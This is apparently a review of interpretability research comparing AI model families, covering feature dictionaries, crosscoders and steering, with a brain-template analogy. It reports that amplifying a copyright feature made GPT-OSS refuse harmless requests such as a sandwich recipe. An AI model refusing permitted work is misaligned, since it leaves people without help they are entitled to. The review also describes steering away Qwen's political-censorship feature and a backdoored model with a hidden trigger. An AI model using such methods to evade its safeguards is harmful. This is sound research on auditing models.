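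Atlas-Alignment used automatically generated labels for Gemma. It then used GPT-4o mini to write the texts for the retrieval test, write the examples for the comparison with Llama's own steering directions, and grade the steered output. If GPT-4o mini interprets a concept narrowly, it could write examples that fit that interpretation and then give higher grades to output that matches it. The steering results would be more convincing if people, or a model from another developer, graded the output.

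Some experiments measure how much a describing model adds, though their models describe activations directly instead of labelling features. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* kept the Llama activations the same and changed the size of the Qwen model that described them. The similarity score rose from 0.323 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.388 with a 14-billion-parameter one. This increase is nearly three times the gap between the best and worst subject models when the describing model stayed the same.

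The researchers also tested the trained describing model without the activations. It still did much better on classification questions than it had before training, so some of its apparently good descriptions were educated guesses. It did poorly on questions about specific facts in the text, which it could not guess. Such questions are therefore a better test of whether a description comes from the subject model.

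A describing model can also make different texts sound alike. In the nine-topic experiment, Kim and colleagues' classifier was 95 per cent accurate on the descriptions of Qwen's activations but 80 per cent accurate when trained and tested on the original texts. They suggest that the tool uses a more consistent vocabulary than the texts do. This consistency makes the descriptions easier to sort, but it could also hide differences between models that an auditor wants to find. To measure the effect on an atlas, researchers could have models from two developers label the same dictionary, then check which labels better predict when each feature is active in new texts.

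## How much independently trained model families share

If every model family represented text the same way, an auditor could use any of them as the reference. Several teams have measured how similar models are without building a common coordinate system. Language models represent ordinary text in very similar ways, but the evidence for similarity is weaker for fine distinctions and rare subjects.

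### The argument for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world behind them.

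The argument rests partly on how training works. The more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer ways of representing its input will suit all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. If training succeeds, its representations satisfy

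f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

The left side measures the similarity of the two representations, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and c is a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.39, plus c. If each event has exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities are the same for images and captions, so an image model and a text model learn the same similarities.

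By the same reasoning, models should differ where their training texts do. If one model's texts link a politician to reform and another's link the same politician to corruption, the probabilities differ, and making the models larger will not remove the difference.

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they found the k most similar items according to each of two models, then calculated the share of items that the two lists had in common. With k = 10, two items in common give a score of 0.2. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were more similar to one another. On 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models were more similar to vision models. However, the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

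### More images and captions

A set of 1,024 images contains few close matches, so two models may pick the same neighbour only because the set has no closer one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small set, both models might choose the only similar car, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption naming the same make.

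The team compared a vision model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLlama 3B, on sets of 1,024 to 15 million items. As the set grew, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from 1.35 shared neighbours per item to 0.08. When the number of neighbours was instead kept at 1 per cent of the set's size, the score remained stable. The two models therefore group items into similar broad categories but differ on fine distinctions.

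They also repeated the original test with 55 language models. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, agreement with the vision model levelled off among recent models instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by benchmarks closer to predicting the next word.

These results weaken the case for convergence between text and images, but language models resemble one another much more closely. The nearest caption was the same in OpenLlama 3B and 13B about 60 per cent of the time, even in a set of a million. Koepke and colleagues also compared six language models from different families on detailed captions of photographs. For each model, they ranked the distances between captions of the same kind of object. The correlations between the models' rankings were between 0.94 and 0.98.

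For an auditor, this is the most encouraging evidence in the study, but it covers a narrow range of text. The captions all describe ordinary photographs and were all written by one model, Gemini. On the original Wikipedia captions, which are much shorter, the correlation for one pair of models from different families was 0.75.

### Similarity by chance

A similarity score can be well above zero even when two sets of activations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. First, for many measures, chance similarity rises with the number of activations per layer relative to the number of texts. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

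Their correction is to shuffle one model's items, so that each caption is paired with a random image, and recompute the score many times. If s is the original score and τ is the level that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

With τ at 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14. When the team reports the best score across many layers, it also takes the best score across those layers in each shuffle.

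Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, a language model's ability correlated at 0.86 with its score on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overall geometry. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is itself a coarse measure.

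Part of this dispute is about how strictly to define agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies disagree because their measures use different criteria. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement across 204 model pairs approaches zero as the criterion becomes stricter.

An auditor who fits a rotation or another linear map needs the models' overall geometry to match, so shared neighbours are not enough. Chance is a smaller concern for Puri and colleagues' Gemma atlas, because they had about 30 texts per feature.

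Language models can have similar representations without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Processing the same text with similar architectures may be enough to produce similar geometry. A CKA of 0.6 between Gemma and Llama would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned the same concepts.

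### The random-seed baseline

Comparisons of features need another baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds learn partly different features. An SAE trained on Gemma and one trained on Llama would therefore differ somewhat even if the two models were identical.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features two SAEs shared when trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model, with the same data in the same order. Each feature has two directions, one in the matrix that detects it and one in the matrix that rebuilds the activations. For each type of direction, they used an algorithm to match every feature with a unique partner in the other SAE, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions led to the same partner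 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the features passed. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent passed. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A label may therefore be missing from a Gemma dictionary only because of the seed.

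In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, and most features reappeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none. The figure is probably higher than in Pythia and Llama because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule considered only one of the two directions.

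Deleting stable features from the SAE's reconstruction did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting unstable ones. The team tested the two groups separately and deleted only a quarter as many stable features, because stable features are active more often. Explanations of unstable features tended to mention fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

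Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they covered much the same region of GPT-2's activations each time. The SAEs divided that region along different directions. A mapping between models could therefore preserve the information in the region even when the labels in two dictionaries do not match.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Two Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size may therefore look more alike than they would if they had been trained with different seeds.

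### Matching features between models

Early comparisons of SAE features found substantial similarity, but mostly between closely related models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs that shared a feature with another pair.

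They then compared the arrangement of the remaining features in the two models using two measures. SVCCA reduces each set of feature directions to its main dimensions and looks for linear combinations that correlate between the models. The other measure compares the distances between features within each model. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features, and the distance measure gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The two arrangements are clearly related, but matching them takes more stretching and mixing than a rotation allows.

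As a control, the team trained SAEs on a version of Pythia 70M with mostly random weights. These SAEs' features had little in common with those from the real Pythia, so the text and the SAE method alone do not explain the similarity.

The scores describe only the features that passed the filters, typically about 20 per cent. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7 per cent passed, and SVCCA was 0.3. The method also compares activity token by token, which requires a shared tokenizer, so both models in each pair came from the same family, such as two generations of Gemma. Lan and colleagues' work is evidence that models in the same family have similar features, but it does not test whether a Gemma dictionary suits Llama.

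In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two more distant designs, the transformer Pythia 160M and a Mamba model of similar size. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, while Mamba carries information forward in a running summary. For each Pythia feature, they searched every layer of Mamba for the feature whose activity correlated with it most over a million tokens. For the seed baseline, they repeated the search in a Pythia model trained with another seed. They also repeated it in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

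| Where the team searched for a match | What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new SAEs | SAE training | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | SAE and model training | 0.725 |
| Mamba | SAE training, model training and design | 0.681 |
| Random SAE | Everything | Below 0.2 |

Mamba's score is 0.319 below a perfect match, which would score 1. Of this shortfall, 0.194 also appears when only the SAEs change, and a further 0.081 when the model's seed changes. The remaining 0.044, about 14 per cent of the shortfall, would be due to the difference in design. This calculation is rough because the effects may not be additive. Mamba also has twice as many layers, and therefore twice as many candidate features, which may have raised its score slightly.

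Some features have larger losses than the average. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia. For 90 per cent, the difference was between −0.23 and 0.07. Features that lose more than 0.23 are the best candidates for concepts that Mamba lacks or represents differently. If they make up half of the remaining 10 per cent, there are about 15,000 of them.

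The test by Wang and colleagues isolates the effect of model design well because both models were trained on the same text, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. It therefore cannot measure the effect of training data, which is probably a more important difference between families such as Gemma and Qwen.

Later work has extended feature comparisons to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary "dense" one on the same billion tokens. They fitted a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features trained on both models at once, and found significantly fewer features unique to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. Both models had only five layers, so the result may not hold for large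 models. If it does, a dense reference model would miss fewer of a mixture-of-experts model's features than a mixture-of-experts reference would miss of a dense model's.

Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text rather than writing from left to right, raise a more basic problem. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes separate SAEs for hidden and visible positions. An ordinary language model has no hidden positions, so an auditor would first have to choose which SAE to compare with the ordinary model's dictionary.

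### Training languages and countries of origin

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares three models of the same design that were trained separately, one on English, one on Chinese and one on French. It finds that their representations of sentences have a common internal structure.

The details can differ even within one language. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Ukrainian. It aligns the models' English vocabularies, then measures where English concepts fall along contrasts such as red to white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the concepts more than changing the seed of an English-only model did. Different languages sometimes pushed the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast.

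This is strong evidence that training data affects representations, because the design includes a seed baseline and the effect persists after alignment. An auditor who uses a mainly English reference model to interpret a Chinese-English model might find the right concept but misjudge what the model associates with it.

There is less evidence on country of origin. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how models arrange emotions. The correlations among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 were all between 0.813 and 0.842, so the Chinese model was about as similar to the other two as they were to each other. Two Llama models of different sizes reached 0.919. This suggests that family matters more than country here, although it is only one pair from one family. Chinese and American models might also be expected to differ more on politically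 sensitive subjects than on emotions, which appear constantly in every model's training text.

### What averages hide

Two models can agree closely on average and still disagree on a rare subject, just as a fit can be good overall and still miss a direction. If their agreement is 0.95 on 990 texts and 0.30 on ten texts about the politics of one small country, the average is still 0.94.

A general collection of text can also make the models appear to agree on the rare subject itself. If the collection contains only one article about a particular minister, both models may place it near articles about other ministers, and the nearest-neighbour score will be high. The collection would need many articles about the same minister to show that one model groups them by policy and the other by scandal. Koepke and colleagues found this pattern between text and images, and the same test on local subjects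 would show whether it also occurs between language models.

Features that are active less often are harder to reproduce. In the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. They found that unstable features matter little, but they averaged over general text, which gives rare features little weight.

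There is a hint in Lan and colleagues' work that features for some subjects match better across models than others. Between the first and second generations of Gemma, features for time, emotions and people's roles matched far better than random pairings did. Features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). There were only 21 country features, so their weaker result could easily be chance, and country features did match clearly between two Pythia models.

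To check whether a reference is safe for a particular subject, researchers would need to measure agreement between the families on many texts about that subject and compare it with the agreement between two seeds of the same model on those texts. Rare features vary more between seeds, so a baseline from general text would make some of this seed variation look like a difference between families.

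## Political and cultural features found in one model and not another

Researchers can train a single dictionary on two models and look for features that only one of them has, instead of reading one model through the other's labels. In 2026, researchers used this approach to find a feature in Qwen that pushes answers towards the Chinese government's positions and one in Llama that pushes them towards claims of American superiority. The research behind the approach also shows that a shared dictionary can miss real differences between models and produce false ones.

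### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which extends an SAE to two or more models. If xᴬ and xᴮ are the activations of models A and B on the same text, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths, f, and uses it to rebuild both:

f = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + b)

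x̂ᴬ = Dᴬf + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Dᴮf + cᴮ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Feature i has one strength, fᵢ, but two directions, dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B. The models can therefore have different numbers of activations and different axes. Training minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

As with an SAE, training balances reconstruction error against a penalty on active features, here weighted by λ.

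To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. The relative decoder norm is

‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 1 means the feature contributes only to model A's reconstruction, 0 means only to model B's, and 0.5 means equally to both.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. Of a million features, each model had between four and five thousand that the other lacked, and the relative norms fell into three clear clusters. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. A few thousand shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models, which may mean that fine-tuning changed how the model uses an existing concept. The relative norm does not show these differences because it compares only lengths.

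### Why joint training favours shared features

A dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, so training favors those that help reconstruct both models over those that help with only one. Suppose a concept reduces the error by 5 in each model that has it and adds a penalty of 2 for each. The net reduction in loss is 6 if both models have the concept and 3 if only one does.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, tested this explanation on artificial activations with known concepts. When the dictionary had room for 4,096 features to represent 450 concepts, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. When it had room for 1,024 features to represent 700 concepts, exclusive features were active more often than shared ones. An exclusive feature can be worth including if it covers several concepts at once, but this makes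 it harder to interpret.

The same pattern appeared in real models. In a comparison of a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated texts. Real models probably have far more concepts than any current dictionary can hold, so competition for places in it should be severe.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature had the same direction in both models and only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty, so it could absorb much of what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. In a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. The team describes these results as preliminary.

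### Features wrongly flagged as exclusive

A crosscoder can also make a concept that both models share look exclusive to one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty causes this.

In "complete shrinkage", the penalty removes a concept's direction from the model where the concept is weaker. Suppose a concept's direction has length 1 in a chat model and 0.1 in its base model, and λ is 0.2. On a text where the feature has strength 1, keeping the base direction at full length adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

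In "latent decoupling", two features represent what a single shared feature could. A shared feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2. A pair of exclusive features, one for each model, with the same strength and directions would have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, so training does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the correct description.

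Minder and colleagues test for shrinkage and decoupling by taking a feature that seems exclusive to the chat model and finding the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's activations. If β is 0.8 for the chat model and 0.6 for the base model, the base-to-chat ratio is 0.75, so the feature is present in both. They repeat the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage, and on its reconstruction, where a high ratio indicates decoupling.

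They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder flagged 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. The problem was much smaller with BatchTopK, a training method that drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. Under this method, a decoupled pair uses two of the permitted features where a shared feature would use one.

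BatchTopK still favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting features separately for each model. More features then looked exclusive to the chat model, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not rise. Some preference for shared features may therefore help prevent false differences.

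### Reserved places for each model

Those experiments compared models with their own fine-tuned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They redesigned the dictionary as a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which has one section for model A, one for model B and one for both. Only features from model A's section and the shared section can help to reconstruct model A, and likewise for B. An exclusive feature therefore has a direction of exactly zero in the other model, and the crosscoder can learn it even if it isn't useful for reconstructing both.

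Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that must translate every word. Such a dictionary might match the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation", so an editor would not notice that the word has no real English equivalent. A DFC is like a dictionary with an added section for words that exist in only one language.

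Training may fill all the reserved places even if a model has fewer exclusive concepts than places. If Llama has only 1,000 exclusive concepts and the dictionary reserves 6,500 places for it, the other 5,500 can fill up with concepts that both models have.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this trade-off on artificial activations for two imaginary models, built from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts. They counted a concept as found if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

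On average over five random seeds, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design. The advantage was greatest when there were more concepts than places in the dictionary, as is probably the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest with the DFC.

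In most settings, the DFC also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in an exclusive section, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that auditors should accept this because they can check false positives but not features that never appear. This is reasonable if the list is short enough to check. The artificial test is also easier than a real comparison, because every shared concept has an exact counterpart under a linear map and a shift.

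### Llama and Qwen

For their main comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They collected 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chat conversations. Because the models have different tokenizers, the software looked for the shortest matching stretches of text. If Llama had "1989" as one token and Qwen had "198" and "9", it paired Llama's activations for "1989" with Qwen's for the final "9". This worked for 99.2 per cent of a sample of 1,000 texts.

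The dictionary had room for 131,072 features, with 5 per cent of the space reserved for each model. This did not reduce the overall accuracy of the reconstruction. To test the shared section, the team took a direction that made Llama flatter the user and rebuilt it for Qwen from the ten closest shared features. Qwen became flattering in much the same way, so the shared section does connect related concepts in the two models.

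Claude Opus 4.1 labeled each feature and flagged those that might matter for safety. In Qwen's section, the team found a broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and "debt trap" diplomacy, the accusation that China uses infrastructure loans to gain influence over poorer countries. Llama's section had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special role in the world.

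The standard crosscoder found only one feature related to the Chinese Communist Party, a broad one that responded to authoritarian governments and censorship, particularly in China and North Korea. It ranked 1,898th among features sorted by how specific they were to Qwen, so an auditor who read only the top thousand would have missed it. The standard crosscoder also found a Llama feature for partisan American politics, ranked 6,063rd, but none for American exceptionalism.

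This comparison favours the DFC, with two caveats. The DFC reserved about 6,550 feature slots for each model, and an auditor who read that many of the standard crosscoder's features would also have reached both of its political ones. The team trained only one standard crosscoder, so chance may explain some of what that crosscoder missed.

### Steering the political features

A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, which may not show how the feature affects the model's answers. Claude's label for the party feature mentions Chinese human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists. The same label would fit a feature that helped Qwen discuss these subjects openly. Only steering showed that the feature pushes answers towards the government's position.

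Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Weakening the feature led Qwen to describe the protests, the use of the military and civilian casualties, while strengthening it led Qwen to defend the government's actions as a way of maintaining stability. Qwen's normal answer about democracy in Hong Kong followed the official line, but slightly weakening the feature made Qwen mention restrictions on candidates and prosecutions of journalists.

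Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the test with 30 questions on sensitive subjects and had Claude rate each answer. Agreement with the Chinese government rose and fell with steering strength, and the answers stayed coherent.

Strengthening the American exceptionalism feature changed Llama's answers, but weakening it had no clear effect. When asked which nation represents the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature slightly strengthened, Llama put the United States first in economic power, innovation, human rights and several other areas.

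This difference matters because strengthening a feature shows what it can do, but researchers have to weaken it to see what it contributes to normal answers. The party feature seems to contribute to Qwen's normal censorship. There is no similar evidence that the exceptionalism feature affects Llama's normal answers, at least to the questions the team asked.

The team also checked that each feature was specific to one country. When asked to describe Italy with the exceptionalism feature strongly amplified, Llama described the United States instead. Qwen brought up the Communist Party when asked about controversies in other countries. These results rule out a general feature for national pride or propaganda. But strong steering often makes a model talk about a feature's subject whatever the question, so the change in Llama's ranking of nations under slight steering is better evidence that the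 feature involves a belief in American superiority.

Steering with each feature in the other model had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence of exclusivity than it seems, because a DFC gives an exclusive feature no direction in the other model. Any direction used to steer that model must come from another method, which may have failed to transfer the concept.

### A feature nobody was looking for

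The team expected to find political features, because earlier research had shown that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the team was surprised to find that only GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted work.

Weakening the feature made GPT-OSS stop refusing requests for song lyrics and passages from novels, but it rarely produced the real text. It invented lyrics for a Taylor Swift song, and its writing became much less coherent, so some of the drop in refusals may come from general disruption. Strengthening the feature gives clearer evidence. GPT-OSS refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When the feature was strengthened less, the model raised the possibility that an explanation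 of photosynthesis might be copyrighted before answering.

The copyright feature is the best example of the method finding a difference that the researchers had not thought to test. It corresponds to a visible difference in behaviour, since DeepSeek's model readily attempts to reproduce copyrighted material. The comparison also found a feature that made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, but the effect was reliable only once the model's text had become incoherent.

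DeepSeek's model also had a party-alignment feature. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3, as the model's name indicates, though Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the result as a replication in a separate Chinese model. The result shows that a new crosscoder can find the feature again with a different partner model, but not that an independently trained Chinese model has one.

### How often each feature appeared

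The team trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 1 per cent and 3 per cent.

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three seeds) | All five DFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
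| Debt diplomacy | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Anthropic cites the totals of five out of five and four out of five as evidence that the findings are reasonably consistent. The size of the reserved sections also changed between runs, so these are not five repeats of one experiment. The three runs at 5 per cent are the right comparison for measuring the effect of chance alone, but three runs are too few for a reliable rate. Features for the Falun Gong religious movement, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in only one run.

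The counts also depend on how the team interpreted the labels. In the 3 per cent run, it counted a feature for "strong claims about American politics, achievements, or defensive statements" as American exceptionalism. It counted Taiwan as missing from the third run at 5 per cent, although the label of that run's broad party feature includes Taiwan's status. That run's dictionary may have combined two concepts that another run kept separate.

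Every run used the same Llama and Qwen models, so an auditor who trained a single DFC and found no feature for Taiwan could not conclude that Qwen has none.

### Thousands of exclusive features

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most features in the exclusive sections do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the first run at 5 per cent, Qwen's section had 5,129 interpretable features and Llama's had 4,133. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important. The team presents five with clear effects on political answers, about one in 120 of those flagged.

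Most of the flagged features concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and similar subjects, and many had a close counterpart in the other model's section. For example, both sections had features for medical misinformation and for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Llama and Qwen refused such requests in similar ways. The two models may represent these subjects differently, or the DFC may have split shared concepts in two, similar to the decoupling that Minder and colleagues describe. The team found no such counterparts for the political features. Llama had no exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese government, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism.

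The team trained a separate linear map between the models to measure exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They used the map to carry a feature's direction from one model to the other, then steered both models along it as they responded to prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the responses were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so the least similar responses score 5. The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's, while shared features from the two designs had nearly identical scores. The political features all scored 5.

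A high score can also mean that the map failed, as Chen and colleagues' map did with a Greek-language direction. In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's examples, a feature with a perfect score made Llama write about floating islands, but its mapped version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen repeated itself in a similar way in two of their other four examples, even though the features had different meanings. The mapped directions may therefore have disrupted Qwen without conveying any concept.

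Other features with perfect scores include hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap-year calculations and software installation in Qwen. Both models can surely discuss all of these topics. The score also depends on one Claude model's judgement, which the team checked by hand in only 25 cases. The scores are reasonable evidence that a DFC isolates features that are hard to transfer, but a score of 5 for the party feature adds little to the steering results.

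### What an exclusive feature means for a reference model

"Exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, that this direction affects Qwen's answers, and that it has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They stress that Llama may also have learned what such alignment means. Llama could represent the same idea by combining several features. Anthropic adds that the method cannot determine whether a feature came from a deliberate decision by the developer or from the training texts.

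The comparison of the two crosscoders supports the narrower conclusion that a dictionary can under-represent what is particular to one model, even when both models contribute equally to training. This happens because shared concepts are more useful for reconstruction. Giving each model its own section of the dictionary helps, but it also produces many false differences.

These experiments do not test an atlas built from one model family. Puri and colleagues trained their dictionary on Gemma alone, so shared and exclusive features did not compete for places in it. A concept found only in Qwen could not have its own feature, but the mapping could still describe it as a combination of Gemma's features. The loss could be larger or smaller than in a crosscoder, and neither study measures it.

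The choice of reference model can affect whether an auditor notices the American exceptionalism feature. In a comparison of two models, the feature stands out as particular to Llama. If Llama were the reference, the feature's label would be one of the standard ones, and nothing would mark it as unusual. If a Gemma atlas has a feature for Chinese human rights issues, the mapping could match it to Qwen's party feature and give the Qwen feature a label much like the one Claude wrote. The label would be right about the subject, but the auditor would not learn from it that the feature helps Qwen censor its answers.

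## Brain-imaging alternatives to a single standard template

Brain researchers have several ways to depend less on one standard template. They can average many brains into one image, build a template for each study or person, label a brain using several atlases, or match people by brain activity instead of anatomy. These methods often improve the fit, but studies that use different templates no longer share coordinates.

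### Averaging shapes as well as images

MNI305 is blurry because its makers averaged the scans after only a linear fit. Guimond, Meunier and Thirion (2000), in *Average Brain Models*, developed a method that also averages the shapes of the brains:

1. Choose one brain as the starting reference.
2. Register every brain in the group to it, first with a linear fit and then with local warping.
3. Average the warped scans. The result has the group's average brightness but the reference's shape.
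4. Average the local deformations that lead from the reference to each brain.
5. Apply the average deformation to the average image, use the result as the new reference, and repeat.

The starting brain's shape should cancel out. Suppose a groove lies at position r in the reference and at positions x₁ to x_N in the N brains of the group. The average deformation moves the groove by the mean of xᵢ − r, so its new position is

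r + (1/N) Σ(xᵢ − r) = x̄

where x̄ is the group's average position. If the groove lies at 50, 54 and 58 mm in three brains, a reference with the groove at 50 mm shifts it by 4 mm, and a reference with the groove at 60 mm shifts it by −6 mm. Both end at 54 mm.

Guimond and colleagues tested this by combining two starting brains with two groups of five people. At first, the references were on average 4.6 to 5.5 mm from the brains in the group. One round reduced this distance to about 3 mm, and further rounds changed it little. Templates made from the same group but different starting brains differed by about 0.9 mm, compared with 3.4 mm before the shapes were averaged.

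### When the starting brain still matters

The cancellation depends on accurate registration. If the software covers only 80 per cent of the distance between matching grooves, the starting brain still contributes 20 per cent of the groove's position after one round and 4 per cent after two. Repetition fixes this error, but it may not help if the software matches a groove to the wrong groove in another brain. The 0.9 mm gap hardly shrank after the first round, so such a shortfall is unlikely to explain it. Guimond and colleagues attribute the gap to registration errors and to the extra smoothing needed to compare the two templates.

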